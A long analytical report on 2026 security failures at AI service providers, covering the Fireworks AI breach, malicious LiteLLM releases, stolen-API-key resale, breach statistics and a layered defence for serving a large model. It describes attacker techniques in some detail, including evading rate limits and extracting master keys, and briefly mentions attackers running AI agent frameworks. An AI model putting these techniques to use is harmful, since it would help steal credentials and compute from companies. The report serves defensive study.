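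Cursor's monitoring detected the unusual activity. The company cancelled Fireworks' key, replaced exposed credentials and shut down some internal services, but the attackers already had another credential that let them change what the marketplace offered. *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Cursor as saying that the attackers put the altered extension "directly on the cache" from which the marketplace served its files. Any checks Cursor ran when developers submitted extensions would therefore not have caught it.

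The extension was available from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, about 11 hours, and reached at most 5,000 users. It tried to collect information about each computer and give the attackers lasting remote access through SSH, a common tool for controlling machines over a network. According to CNA, Cursor assessed that a key step would have failed on most machines because it required administrator rights. Neither Anthropic's original extension nor Cursor's own program had changed.

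The attackers needed every link in this chain, so Cursor or Fireworks could have stopped them in several places:

| Link | What could have broken it |
|---|---|
| The attackers obtain the key that Fireworks holds | Narrower permission: a key that expires within hours and works only from Fireworks' network |
| They copy old session records | Shorter retention: deleting records after the job that needs them |
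| They find credentials in the records | Removing secrets before storage; credentials that expire |
| They enter Cursor's internal tools | Narrower permission: a second login step, or access only from company devices |
| They find more credentials there, including those sent to support | Removing secrets from support messages; shorter retention |
| They keep a working credential after Cursor responds | Faster notice; replacing every credential they could have seen |
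| They put an altered extension in the marketplace | Narrower permission: separate approval for changes to the cache |
| Users' programs install it | Checking the original publisher's signature before installation |

Faster notice could have helped at more than one point. Fireworks notified affected customers of the first intrusion between 7 and 9 October. If Cursor was among them, it had almost three weeks to find the credentials in its own files before the attackers used the last of them. If Cursor learned later, an earlier warning would have given it that time.

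Deleting old records and removing secrets work best together. Suppose a company stores 10,000 session records a day, and one in 10,000 contains a working credential. After a year, the store holds 365 such credentials. Keeping records for only 30 days leaves 30 credentials, while removing 99% of credentials before storage leaves about four after a year. With both measures, the store would hold a working credential less than a third of the time. This assumes the filter's mistakes are independent, but a filter that doesn't recognise a company's internal password format may miss every password in that format.

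Cursor's Privacy Mode shows how well not collecting data can protect users. According to the company, the breach did not affect users who had turned it on. The session records came only from users who had left it off, which let Cursor use their data for training.

### What protective architecture could have done

Egress limits would have slowed the theft of Uber's images but not the text. If the 149,000 images were 500 kB each, copying them at 10 Mbit/s would take about 17 hours, still less than the two days between the intruder's access and Uber's response. The extracted text, at 200 bytes per person, would take 24 seconds. A cap on the number of records a supplier can read per day would have protected both equally.

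Two-party authorisation could have stopped someone who stole one employee's login from opening customers' accounts. It is harder to apply to credentials that programs use, because nobody can approve thousands of automatic requests a day. Cybernews reports that after the breach Fireworks removed unnecessary privileges and made it harder to create new credentials without permission. These changes limit what a stolen credential can do even when no second person has to approve its use.

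A service built like Apple's Private Cloud Compute has no administrative login that reveals users' data, so internal credentials would have been much less useful to an attacker. But Fireworks has reported no impact on its inference product, so protecting only live requests this way would have left the datasets and secrets exposed. Fireworks would have had to protect its storage and evaluation jobs too.

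Uber could have kept the licences encrypted and released the key only to an approved program, as in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design. An intruder with only the storage credentials would then have copied unreadable files. But Uber said the intruder also used data flows made possible by the compromise of Fireworks' systems. If those flows had passed through the approved program, it might have decrypted the licences for the intruder as it would have for Fireworks.

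In the second intrusion, confidential computing could in principle have protected customers' data from the cloud company and from anyone who had compromised that company. It is poorly suited to development machines, because engineers change the software constantly and would need approval for every version. It would be simpler to keep real customer data off these machines and test with invented data.

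Anthropic's rule of rejecting requests from outside approved networks would have helped if the attackers used Cursor's key from their own computers, but not if they worked from inside Fireworks' network. Keys that expire quickly have a similar weakness, because an intruder who still controls the supplier's server can request a new one.

Customers can use only the security controls their cloud company offers. A Wiz survey of storage services at six smaller cloud companies, summarised in the newsletter tl;dr sec, found that only three could restrict a key to reading or to one storage area, and only two recorded individual accesses to files. The survey does not concern the Fireworks breaches, but customers of the three services without key restrictions could not have applied some of the narrower permissions in the table.

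David argues that customers cannot adequately judge this risk from a SOC 2 report (an auditor's assessment of a company's controls) or a promise of zero data retention. A provider can delete every prompt after answering it and still hold a customer's datasets, stored keys and access to outside storage. David advises companies to find out what their AI vendors hold and can access, and to practise cutting them off.

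### The Mixpanel incident: a supplier with less to lose

A year earlier, OpenAI had also lost data through a supplier, with much milder consequences. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to study how people used the website where developers manage their API accounts. On 9 November 2025, Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had copied a dataset from its systems.

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that the dataset may have included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, the websites people had come from, and account identifiers. The dataset contained no prompts, answers, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI later clarified that the incident also affected some ChatGPT users who had contacted its help centre or logged in to the developer website.

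OpenAI received the affected dataset from Mixpanel on 25 November, 16 days after the discovery, and published its statement the next day. It then stopped using Mixpanel and began reviewing its other suppliers. Developers did not have to replace their keys. The main danger was phishing, in which a criminal pretends to be a trusted company. A security adviser quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* called the data low in sensitivity but useful for writing convincing fraudulent messages.

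| Company and supplier | What the attackers obtained | What remained to be done |
|---|---|---|
| Uber and Fireworks | Licence images and personal details | Drivers have to watch for fraud; their names and birth dates stay the same |
| Notion and Fireworks | Conversation transcripts | Users can replace passwords they typed but cannot recover the text |
| Cursor and Fireworks | Session records, then credentials and internal data | Cursor had to replace credentials and rebuild its marketplace |
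| OpenAI and Mixpanel | Account details | Users have to watch for phishing |

Mixpanel's delay mattered less because the data did not give access to any system. An attacker with a working password would have had time in those sixteen days to reach other systems, as happened at Cursor.

OpenAI could keep prompts and keys away from Mixpanel because counting website visits does not require them, but Uber could not have had Fireworks read licences without sending them. A company that uses an inference provider therefore has to rely more on sending only the necessary parts of its data and deleting them promptly. Even OpenAI may have sent more than it needed to, because Mixpanel could probably have counted visits using random identifiers while OpenAI kept the list of names and email addresses to itself.

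## Stolen API keys: the LiteLLM gateway and the attacks of October 2026

OpenAI could keep its API keys away from Mixpanel, but a gateway that forwards requests to several model providers needs an API key for each one. A company that sends all its requests through one gateway can change models without rewriting its programs. However, an intruder who takes over the gateway can use the keys to spend the company's money at every provider.

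LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects to more than 100 model providers. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that Wiz found it in roughly a third of cloud environments. Each server has a master key that gives administrative control of the gateway. The server may also have permissions in the company's cloud account and connections to internal tools.

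### The malicious releases of March 2026

On 24 March 2026 an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public website from which programmers download Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran in its release process and that attackers had compromised. LiteLLM believed the attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to upload the two versions directly to PyPI. Checking the source code on GitHub would not have revealed the attack, because the malicious code was not there.

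The malicious code collected database passwords, SSH keys, cloud credentials and environment variables, including any API keys stored there. It encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. A company that let its gateway connect only to its model providers would have blocked the transfer.

According to LiteLLM, the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives a time that implies three hours. The attack affected people who installed or upgraded LiteLLM during that period without specifying an older version, including some who received it as a dependency of other software. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image were unaffected because the image specified exact versions of its components.

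Even a short exposure can do a lot of damage. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153 GB archive of stolen data to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung and Cisco. This does not show that the thieves entered all those companies' systems, but the Mercor breach, which reportedly helped outsiders find Claude Mythos, began with this compromise. 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* quotes the security researcher Kevin Beaumont as saying that some of the stolen keys still worked almost five months later.

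### How an unrevoked key led to a second attack

LiteLLM then made its release process much stricter by signing its packages and allowing only an account tied to a particular office laptop to publish them, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. An attacker nevertheless published another malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that somebody at LiteLLM had put in a public code repository in May. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* reports that the team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled this one. On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter an experimental LiteLLM system and take a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account. With that token, the attacker could access all of LiteLLM's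 repositories and obtain two engineers' tokens.

LiteLLM relaxed the laptop rule at the start of the week the malicious version came out, so that any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker triggered the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Two-party authorisation is meant to require two people, but this process checked only for two accounts. Requiring each engineer to confirm with a physical security key would have made the attack harder.

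LiteLLM's own release process signed the malicious package, so the signature was valid. The package was on PyPI for less than two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. The attacker also replaced the official Docker image, which had been safe in March. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

A company that waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided both attacks. It would still need a way to install urgent security fixes sooner, because attackers also exploit flaws in older versions.

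### Flaws and default keys in the gateway

Wiz ran decoy servers for 90 days to study attacks on LiteLLM and other AI software. Its *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attackers exploiting two of the three flaws in the table below. The version numbers come from Expert Insights and eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

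| Flaw in LiteLLM | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Fixed in | Seen on Wiz's decoys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-59821 | Administrator access | Control of the server | 1.82.0 | Not reported |
| CVE-2026-42271 | A valid login, or a second flaw in another component | Control of the server | 1.83.7 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Any token, even a single character | Use of some tools connected to the gateway | 1.84.0 | Yes |

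On 7 July, attackers exploited the single-character flaw on a decoy, ten weeks after the fix came out and a day before the flaw appeared in the public register. They used CVE-2026-42271 to install software that mines cryptocurrency at the owner's expense.

Some attackers knew LiteLLM well enough to search the running program's memory for the master key, because it was not in any file. They also asked the model behind the gateway for its name. According to Wiz, the answer helps an attacker decide whether to steal the provider's key, use the model through the gateway or move on.

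In February 2026 Wiz scanned 3,074 LiteLLM servers on the internet and found that 294 accepted the default master key from LiteLLM's documentation. Of these, 191 required no key at all. This is a misconfiguration, but an unsafe default makes it more likely, as with Ollama.

### The wave of October and early November 2026

Platforms where programmers build and host AI software store many customers' keys, so they attract the same thieves as gateways do. The Wiz report *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) listed nine such platforms, including Fireworks, that had disclosed incidents in October. According to Infobae, the count reached at least 14 in early November. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that by 23 November vendors had disclosed twenty related incidents beyond the original nine.

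In many of these incidents, the attackers searched for environment variables, especially those containing AI model keys. The hosting company Northflank told its customers to "assume all environment variables have been decrypted", according to KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026). Some customers had already found strangers using their AI keys. Another platform, Zeabur, announced that it would close because of its incident.

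The attack on Railway, an application host, combined several weaknesses. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* describes how the attacker used an unknown software flaw to steal a credential meant for building customers' programs. An internal system wrongly accepted that credential for other purposes, which gave the attacker Railway's source code. The code helped the attacker find a misconfiguration that led to a machine able to decrypt customers' environment variables, so encrypting the stored keys did not protect them.

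Railway removed the intruder a day after the attack began, but the intruder had already obtained the variables of up to 100,000 workspaces. The intruder had searched for variable names that matched AI providers' keys. Railway estimated the unauthorised use of those keys at $740,000.

The attackers got into other platforms in different ways. Fireworks, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed stolen credentials, Warp suspected a supplier, and OpenCode blamed an old system. At Chainstack, the attacker entered through a test system that still had its default administrator password, according to The Block's *Chainstack says AI-powered security breach exposed customer data; threat now contained* (2026).

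Wiz found no vulnerability common to all the incidents and did not attribute them all to one group. Several platforms reported attacks by AI agents, and Chainstack identified the tool as ARTEX, an open-source framework for such attacks. But ARTEX has hundreds of modified copies, and McCarthy and Ramati warn that unrelated attackers use them. The incidents may have resembled each other partly because stolen AI keys had become easy to sell.

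### From theft to resale

LLMjacking is the use or resale of access to a language model through stolen credentials, at the victim's expense. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* summarises findings on this trade that Google's threat intelligence group and its incident-response business, Mandiant, published in November 2026.

Thieves look for keys in public code and for cloud credentials that let them create new keys. They also look for model servers open to the internet, like the Ollama servers described earlier. One group tested keys with requests too small to trigger its victims' alerts. Other criminals, whom Google calls "LLM mixers", combine many stolen keys into one service and sell subscriptions. Like LiteLLM, such a service forwards requests to many providers, and it can switch to another key when a victim cancels one.

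One of these services, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of leading models, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google thinks Jet Night could profit at that price only by using stolen keys. One of its suppliers made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, which cost the victim almost $1 million. The service also announced several outages, which probably occurred because victims had cancelled their keys.

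Even companies that do not use AI can receive such a bill. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim had switched off its cloud company's AI services and the intruder switched them back on. Companies can prevent this by denying ordinary accounts permission to enable these services.

Some buyers may want stolen access for distillation, which is training one model on another's answers. OpenCode and CommandCode blamed their incidents on distillation attempts. Railway suspected that criminals had resold its customers' keys for the same purpose but had not confirmed it.

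A victim may not notice the theft for weeks. In March 2026 an attacker stole a key from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and used about $600,000 in credits in three weeks. A researcher's app had exposed the key because its login check had failed without warning. The credits were free to METR, so it did not lose that money. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* explains that METR's own experiments used so many tokens that the theft did not stand out, and that METR had no way to limit spending on the key.

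### What a limit would have saved

Read and McCarthy traced two companies' keys from one of the October breaches. Within 30 minutes of the theft, somebody tested both with a single request. For several days afterwards, a small program made 14 to 120 calls a day on each key, apparently to check that it still worked.

After four days, the attackers began using one of the keys (key A) heavily. They made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours, or about 7 a second, and roughly 90% succeeded. The other key (key B) had some restrictions. According to Infobae, it appeared after seven days in what looked like a resale pool, where a single address made 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, or about 36 a second. More than a million of those calls succeeded.

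Wiz estimated the combined cost at over $100,000 at list prices. That works out to roughly 6 cents per call across about 1.72 million successful calls. The table applies that price to both keys, on the assumptions that the attackers called at a steady rate, that the limits applied to successful calls, and that nobody else was using the keys.

| Limit on each key | Cost on key A | Cost on key B | Total saved |
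|---|---|---|---|
| None | $43,200 | $60,000 | None |
| $500 in any 24 hours | $1,000 | $500 | $101,700 |
| $5,000 in any 24 hours | $10,000 | $5,000 | $88,200 |
| 1 call a second | $6,500 | $2,800 | $93,900 |
| 10 calls a second | $43,200 | $28,100 | $31,900 |

With a $500 cap, key A would have stopped working after about 21 minutes and key B after less than seven. The company's own programs would have stopped too, so the company needs a cap above its normal spending. A limit of ten calls a second would not have affected key A, because the attackers made fewer than ten successful calls a second.

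Spending caps are also more reliable because the price of a call varies. The calls that Jet Night's supplier made cost almost $2 each, over 30 times as much as those in the table. At that price, one call a second for eight hours would still have cost up to $57,600, whereas a cap would have limited the bill to $500.

A spending cap has to take effect quickly. If the provider calculated spending an hour late, the attackers could have spent another $4,600 on key B before it stopped working. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before the service slowed them down.

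### How attackers get around rate limits

Attackers can avoid a rate limit by spreading their calls over many regions, accounts or keys. Key A's permissions let the attackers use a service that distributed calls across regions, so the provider slowed only about 6% of the calls. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes another attacker who kept creating and deleting accounts inside a victim's cloud service. A limit on each key or account does little against this, so the provider needs to apply one limit to the customer's whole organisation, and the customer needs to restrict who can create accounts and keys.

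Blocking suspicious internet addresses does not help much either. In one campaign that Wiz tracked, nearly every request came from a different address, and the attackers used more than 220 addresses against a single target. A list of approved addresses works better, because it blocks unknown addresses from their first request.

### Which remedies need the provider

The table shows how the main remedies might have affected keys A and B. Most need both the provider and the customer to act.

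| Remedy | Effect on keys A and B | What the provider has to do | What the customer has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials that expire within hours | Would have expired days before the heavy use | Issue them | Change its programs to renew them | An intruder still inside the platform can get new ones |
| Keys tied to a network | Would have refused the first test | Check the caller's address | List the approved addresses | An intruder may work from an approved network |
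| Keys tied to a model | Would have blocked any expensive models the companies did not need | Offer the restriction | Choose the models | Does not protect the models on the list |
| Spending cap | Would have limited the loss to a chosen amount | Stop requests at the cap | Set the amount | Can interrupt the customer's own work |
| Alert on first use from a new place | Could have given four to seven days' warning | Record where calls come from | Respond quickly | Does nothing if nobody responds |

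Network restrictions would have suited these two keys especially well, because both companies had mainly used them from the breached platform's machines, while the thief's first test came from a home internet address. But some platforms send many customers' requests from the same addresses, so an attacker with an ordinary account on such a platform might still get through.

Alerts based on a change of location can catch small tests that spending alerts would miss. They would also have suited METR better than spending alerts because its normal use was so heavy. METR later added spending alerts where it could, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*.

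The provider has to enforce the spending cap itself, because a thief who takes the provider's key can send requests directly to the provider and bypass any limits the company has set in its gateway. An adviser quoted in Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) also recommends a separate key for each project, which lets the customer cancel a stolen key without interrupting its other work.

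Customers often don't set these limits unless prompted. A security director quoted in Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat* says that companies may give developers high spending limits and broad permissions to encourage experiments. Providers could start every account with a low spending limit and require separate approval to raise it.

Providers have less reason to do this if they refuse refunds, because they still get paid for the thief's requests. After the Railway breach, Amazon and Google began refunding customers, while OpenAI reviewed claims individually. OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, kept to its no-refund policy. Railway promised to cover what providers would not refund.

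## What the eight cases share and where they differ

The table compares the eight cases by whether a better-designed service would have prevented them. Refunding the charges on a stolen key does not answer that question. Anthropic's 2026 disclosures have three rows because their causes differ. "Design" means that the software and settings worked as intended but still let information out.

| Case | Asset at stake | First failure | Kind | What limited the damage | Would weight protection or confidential computing have prevented it? |
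|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weight security | Model weights | None publicly known | – | – | – |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | Users' requests | None publicly known | – | – | – |
| vLLM's media flaw | Weights, prompts and credentials | A decoder wrote outside its memory | Vulnerability | A patch; only video models were at risk | No, but egress limits would slow the theft of large weights |
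| Shared prompt caches | Other customers' text | Unrelated customers shared a cache | Design | Attackers had to guess the text | No |
| DeepSeek's database | Chat logs, API keys | The database required no password | Misconfiguration | Wiz's warning | Confidential computing might have, if the service kept no readable logs |
| Anthropic's drafts | Unpublished plans | The content system answered anyone | Misconfiguration | Fortune's warning | No |
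| Claude Code's source | Source code | A release included a source map | Human error | The package held no weights or customer data | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Use of a restricted model | A contractor's account reportedly opened the wrong model | Misconfiguration, if the reports are right | The group reportedly made harmless requests | No |
| Fireworks AI | Customers' data, models and secrets | An intruder used internal credentials | Stolen credential | Uber's separate storage; Cursor's Privacy Mode | Confidential computing would have helped if it covered stored data |
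| LiteLLM and stolen API keys | Keys and paid access | Attackers compromised a security scanner in March and used a published key in October | Stolen credential, after human error in October | Fixed software versions in March; cancelled keys | No |

### Where architecture helped and where it did not

Weight protection would not have prevented any of the eight failures, and confidential computing might have helped only at DeepSeek and Fireworks. DeepSeek's logs, Anthropic's drafts and source code, and the datasets at Fireworks were outside the kind of protected area that Anthropic built for weights and Apple built for requests. In the Mythos, Fireworks and API-key cases, the outsiders had a working account or credential, so there was no obvious reason to refuse them access.

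An attack using the vLLM flaw would succeed because the program that has to read the data contains a mistake. Neither explanation fits this case, since the weights and prompts are inside the area that an architecture would protect, and no customer's account gives permission to run commands on the server. Architecture can still reduce the loss, as egress limits do for weights and Apple's routing does for requests.

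Shared caches are a different kind of exception because the architecture itself caused the leak. Separate caches fix this, but confidential computing probably would not, since encrypting memory does not change how quickly a cached answer arrives. Zhou and colleagues found no study that had tested confidential computing with shared caches.

Uber's experience also shows that a system can contain an intruder who has passed its identity checks by limiting what each credential can reach. The intruder's credentials worked, but they opened only the storage that Uber had set up for Fireworks. Apple applies such limits most strictly, while a LiteLLM gateway, with its single master key, has almost none.

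### How breaches begin elsewhere

The eight cases were chosen for their variety, so they cannot show how common each cause is. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, with data from almost a hundred contributors. IBM (2026) sponsored a study of 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Underhill, 2026) breaks those breaches down by cause.

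| Source | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Breaches that began with a software vulnerability | 31% |
| Verizon | Breaches that began with abuse of credentials | 13% |
| Verizon | Breaches with abuse of credentials at any stage | 39% |
| Verizon | Breaches in which people unintentionally played a part | 62% |
| Verizon | Breaches that involved a third party | 48% |
| IBM | Breaches caused by a malicious attack | 55% |
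| IBM | Breaches caused by human error | 23% |
| IBM | Breaches caused by an IT failure | 22% |

Verizon's first two figures exclude breaches that resulted from errors or from insiders' misuse of their access, so they do not show whether vulnerabilities are more common than mistakes. Credential abuse fell from 22% a year earlier partly because Verizon began to separately count pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust. Without that change, the figure would have been 16%.

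The 39% figure is more relevant to hosted models because it includes credentials that attackers used after getting in some other way. For example, an analyst who recorded only the first step of the Railway attack would file it under vulnerabilities, although much of the damage came from the use of stolen credentials.

Verizon's 62% and IBM's 23% measure different things. If an employee types a password into a fake website, Verizon counts the resulting breach under the human element because the employee played a part in it. IBM would presumably count the same breach as malicious, because its three causes add up to 100% and its study treats phishing as a form of attack. Neither figure means that telling employees to be careful would prevent that share of breaches.

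The share of breaches involving third parties rose from 30% to 48% in a year. Verizon counts suppliers whose software contains a flaw or back door, as LiteLLM's malicious releases did; suppliers that hold a customer's data, as Fireworks held Notion's transcripts; and suppliers with a connection into a customer's systems, as Fireworks had through the key Cursor gave it. The 48% overlaps with the 31%, because a flaw in a supplier's software can count as third-party involvement.

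Verizon counts a breach only if an unauthorised party definitely obtained data. An Ollama server left open to the internet would not qualify if nobody is known to have read its data. The executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* puts errors at 8% of breaches, compared with 25% two years earlier. Part of this fall is probably due to a change in the sample, because Verizon now collects more cases in bulk from extortion and espionage campaigns. Adding thousands of ransomware cases lowers the share of errors even if people make just as many.

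IBM's sample includes only breaches of 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*. A theft of one model or one API key might not fit that range, and the theft of more than 149,000 Uber drivers' details would exceed it. Attackers most often got in through phishing in IBM's study and through a software vulnerability in Verizon's, so the ranking of entry methods depends heavily on the sample.

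Both reports cover organisations in general, and few of those host large models. However, IBM asked about attacks on AI models and applications, and more than 20% of its 602 organisations reported them. The most common causes were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) concludes that many of these breaches came from weaknesses around the model. That agrees with the eight cases, but the figures for causes are based on only about 120 organisations, of which roughly 30 reported each cause.

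### What researchers study

Academic research emphasises different problems. Of the 120 studies that Zhou and colleagues classified, 44.2% concern the model's behaviour, such as whether a user can trick it into breaking its rules. Only 13.3% address whether customers get the model and the bill they agreed to, whether the service stays available at a bounded cost, or whether anyone can trace its outputs and audit it.

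The real imbalance is probably larger, because the researchers tried to find every study on service integrity and on availability and cost, but took only a representative selection of the many on behaviour. The percentages overlap because one study can have several goals. Users' data appears in 38.3% of the studies and the confidentiality of models and applications in 20.8%, so research has not neglected secrecy.

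None of the 50 defences in the survey protects against attacks on availability or cost, and none addresses attackers in the supply chain. Only one protects customers from others who share the engine. Researchers tested 30% of the defences on a commercial service, compared with 64.3% of the attacks and measurements, so it is often unclear whether a published defence would work on the services customers use.

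More research would help with shared caches, where providers have to choose between speed and secrecy. It would have done little to protect DeepSeek's database, because engineers have known for decades that databases need passwords. Failures like DeepSeek's also fall outside the survey's scope, so its figures do not show how much research they receive.

### What disclosed incidents leave out

The table may make architecture look less useful than it is. If an egress limit stops a thief, the company has no leak to announce and may not want to reveal how its defence works. Outsiders can easily find careless errors, as they did with DeepSeek's logs and Claude Code's source map, but they cannot check in the same way whether an intruder has copied a model from a private network.

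This bias affects how often each kind of failure appears more than it affects the table's last column. For example, whether an egress limit would have kept a source map out of a public package does not depend on how many thefts the limit has stopped elsewhere. But the cases cannot support a claim that architecture rarely stops attacks, because that would require a count of all attempts, including the unsuccessful ones.

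Verizon's data reduces the bias somewhat, because its contributors include insurers, police and companies that investigate breaches, who see cases that never become public. The data still misses breaches that nobody noticed. Security tests can also help, because the testers know what they tried. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers from the security company Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code. By Anthropic's account, the October test of its own systems did not reach the weights, but a single test cannot rule out other routes.

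As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's complete weights. The nearest known cases involved a single layer recovered from some OpenAI models and incomplete customer weights that intruders obtained at Fireworks.

How reassuring this is depends on how likely a theft would be to become public. Suppose someone puts the chance that a theft has happened at 20%. If half of all thefts became public, hearing of none would lower that estimate to about 11%. If only one in ten did, it would lower it to about 18%. A criminal who sold or published the weights would probably attract attention. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the company itself might not know, because copying the weights would leave the original files in place.

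The silence also does not show that the companies' architecture has stopped such a service. A state might have failed to steal the weights, succeeded without anyone noticing, or not seriously tried. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report that assessments put both companies at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale. Reuters could not verify the report. If the report is right, the companies' protections are below the level designed to stop even the standard operations of leading state agencies.

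### Whether AI is changing the balance

Software vulnerabilities could become a larger cause of breaches because attackers can use AI to find flaws and write the code to exploit them. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint in October 2026 gives some support for this. Sherri Davidoff, who runs a security consultancy, polls other specialists every three months about the attacks they see. A year earlier, almost none had seen signs of AI, but in the latest quarter it had become routine. She said attackers use it to build exploits quickly, among other things. The same week, website owners rushed to patch new flaws that could have let attackers take over as many as 70% of the world's websites.

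Verizon's figures are weaker evidence, although vulnerabilities rose from 20% to 31% of first entry points in a year. The data ends in October 2025, before the latest frontier models, as Verizon (2026) acknowledges in its press release. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), the researchers attribute the rise more to slow patching than to AI.

The patching figures fit that explanation. The typical organisation had to fix 16 vulnerabilities from CISA's list of exploited flaws, up from 11 the year before, and the median time to fix one completely rose from 32 to 43 days. Of the flaws that attackers exploited almost every day, 80% had entered the public register before 2024, so attackers did not need AI to discover them.

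Verizon also analysed Anthropic's records of 793 attackers caught misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the techniques they used to get into systems, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting vulnerabilities. Most of their techniques overall were well known, and fewer than 2.5% were rare. The records cover only attackers caught using one company's models, so they may miss the most skilled ones. But they suggest that AI was mainly speeding up familiar methods, including deceiving people. IBM likewise found that AI-enabled breaches mostly involved deepfake impersonation and malware.

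AI can therefore increase the number of attacks through vulnerabilities without changing their share much. If 30 of 100 breaches begin with a vulnerability, and AI doubles those while increasing the rest by half, the total becomes 165. Vulnerabilities then account for 60 of them, or 36%.

The attacks of October 2026 show why the share may be hard to interpret even once data for that year is available. Colin Parsons, the victim in the Journal's article, had stored credentials with OpenCode. The attackers may have used AI to get into the platform, but they could spend $449 of his money because the keys stored there worked.

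AI can also help defenders by finding flaws before attackers do, but this protects a service only if its operator installs the fix. In Verizon's data, at least 60% of known exploited flaws were still unfixed a week after detection in every year from 2022 to 2025. IBM found that only 18% of organisations used AI agents to manage vulnerabilities. If AI finds flaws faster than companies can patch them, the share of breaches that begin with a vulnerability will probably keep rising, even if defenders find many of those flaws first.

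## A layered defence for serving a large model

If attackers find flaws faster than companies can patch them, a provider has to expect any single protection to fail sometimes. Defence in depth means using several independent protections so that the failure of one does not expose the asset.

A hypothetical provider serves a one-trillion-parameter model to 4,000 tenants, including the clinic. The model's weights take up 1 TB. The provider has 300 employees. Its 200 inference servers together send out about 350 GB of answers a day at full load. It also stores fine-tuned adapters, uploaded files and the API keys that customers' jobs use to reach other services. These figures and the costs below are illustrative.

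### Staff identity and access

Employees log in with physical security keys, so a stolen password is useless on its own. Access to the weights or to tenants' text requires two-party authorisation and ends after a few hours. The second person must confirm with their own security key, because stolen tokens alone let the attacker at LiteLLM pose as two engineers. Each permission also covers only one model, which prevents a contractor who evaluates one model from opening another, as one reportedly did with Claude Mythos.

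This layer stops outsiders who have stolen a login and makes theft harder for a single dishonest employee. If engineers make 40 requests a day, and each takes ten minutes of the engineer's time and two of the approver's, the provider loses eight hours of work a day, about what one full-time employee works.

The security team can test the layer by taking over a volunteer's account and seeing how far the team can get with it. It can also send approvers requests with weak reasons and count how many they approve.

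### Build and release

A dedicated machine builds each release from reviewed source code. It uses exact versions of outside packages that have been public for at least a day, a delay that would have avoided both malicious LiteLLM releases. A program then compares the finished package with a list of permitted files, a check that would have caught the source map in Claude Code. After two engineers confirm the release, a separate service signs it, and the inference servers run only code with that signature.

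These checks stop most tampered packages and accidental publications, but not a flaw that the reviewers missed. They also slow down every release. Urgent fixes need a faster route, in which an engineer examines the new package instead of waiting a day.

A tester can add a forbidden but harmless file to a release, then try to give both approvals from one laptop. The provider should also measure how long an urgent fix takes to reach all 200 servers. If it takes weeks, the release process is too slow for flaws like the one in vLLM's video decoding.

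### Network and outgoing data

The provider divides its network into zones for the public gateway, the inference servers, storage and administration. The outer firewall accepts internet connections only to the gateway, so a forgotten database like DeepSeek's would be unreachable from outside. The inference servers cannot open connections to the internet. They load weights from storage and return answers through the gateway, which caps how much data each server and the whole fleet can send.

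The caps slow theft of the model's weights but not of small secrets. The fleet's normal answers add up to about a third of the model's size every day, so the provider also recomputes a sample of them to check for hidden data.

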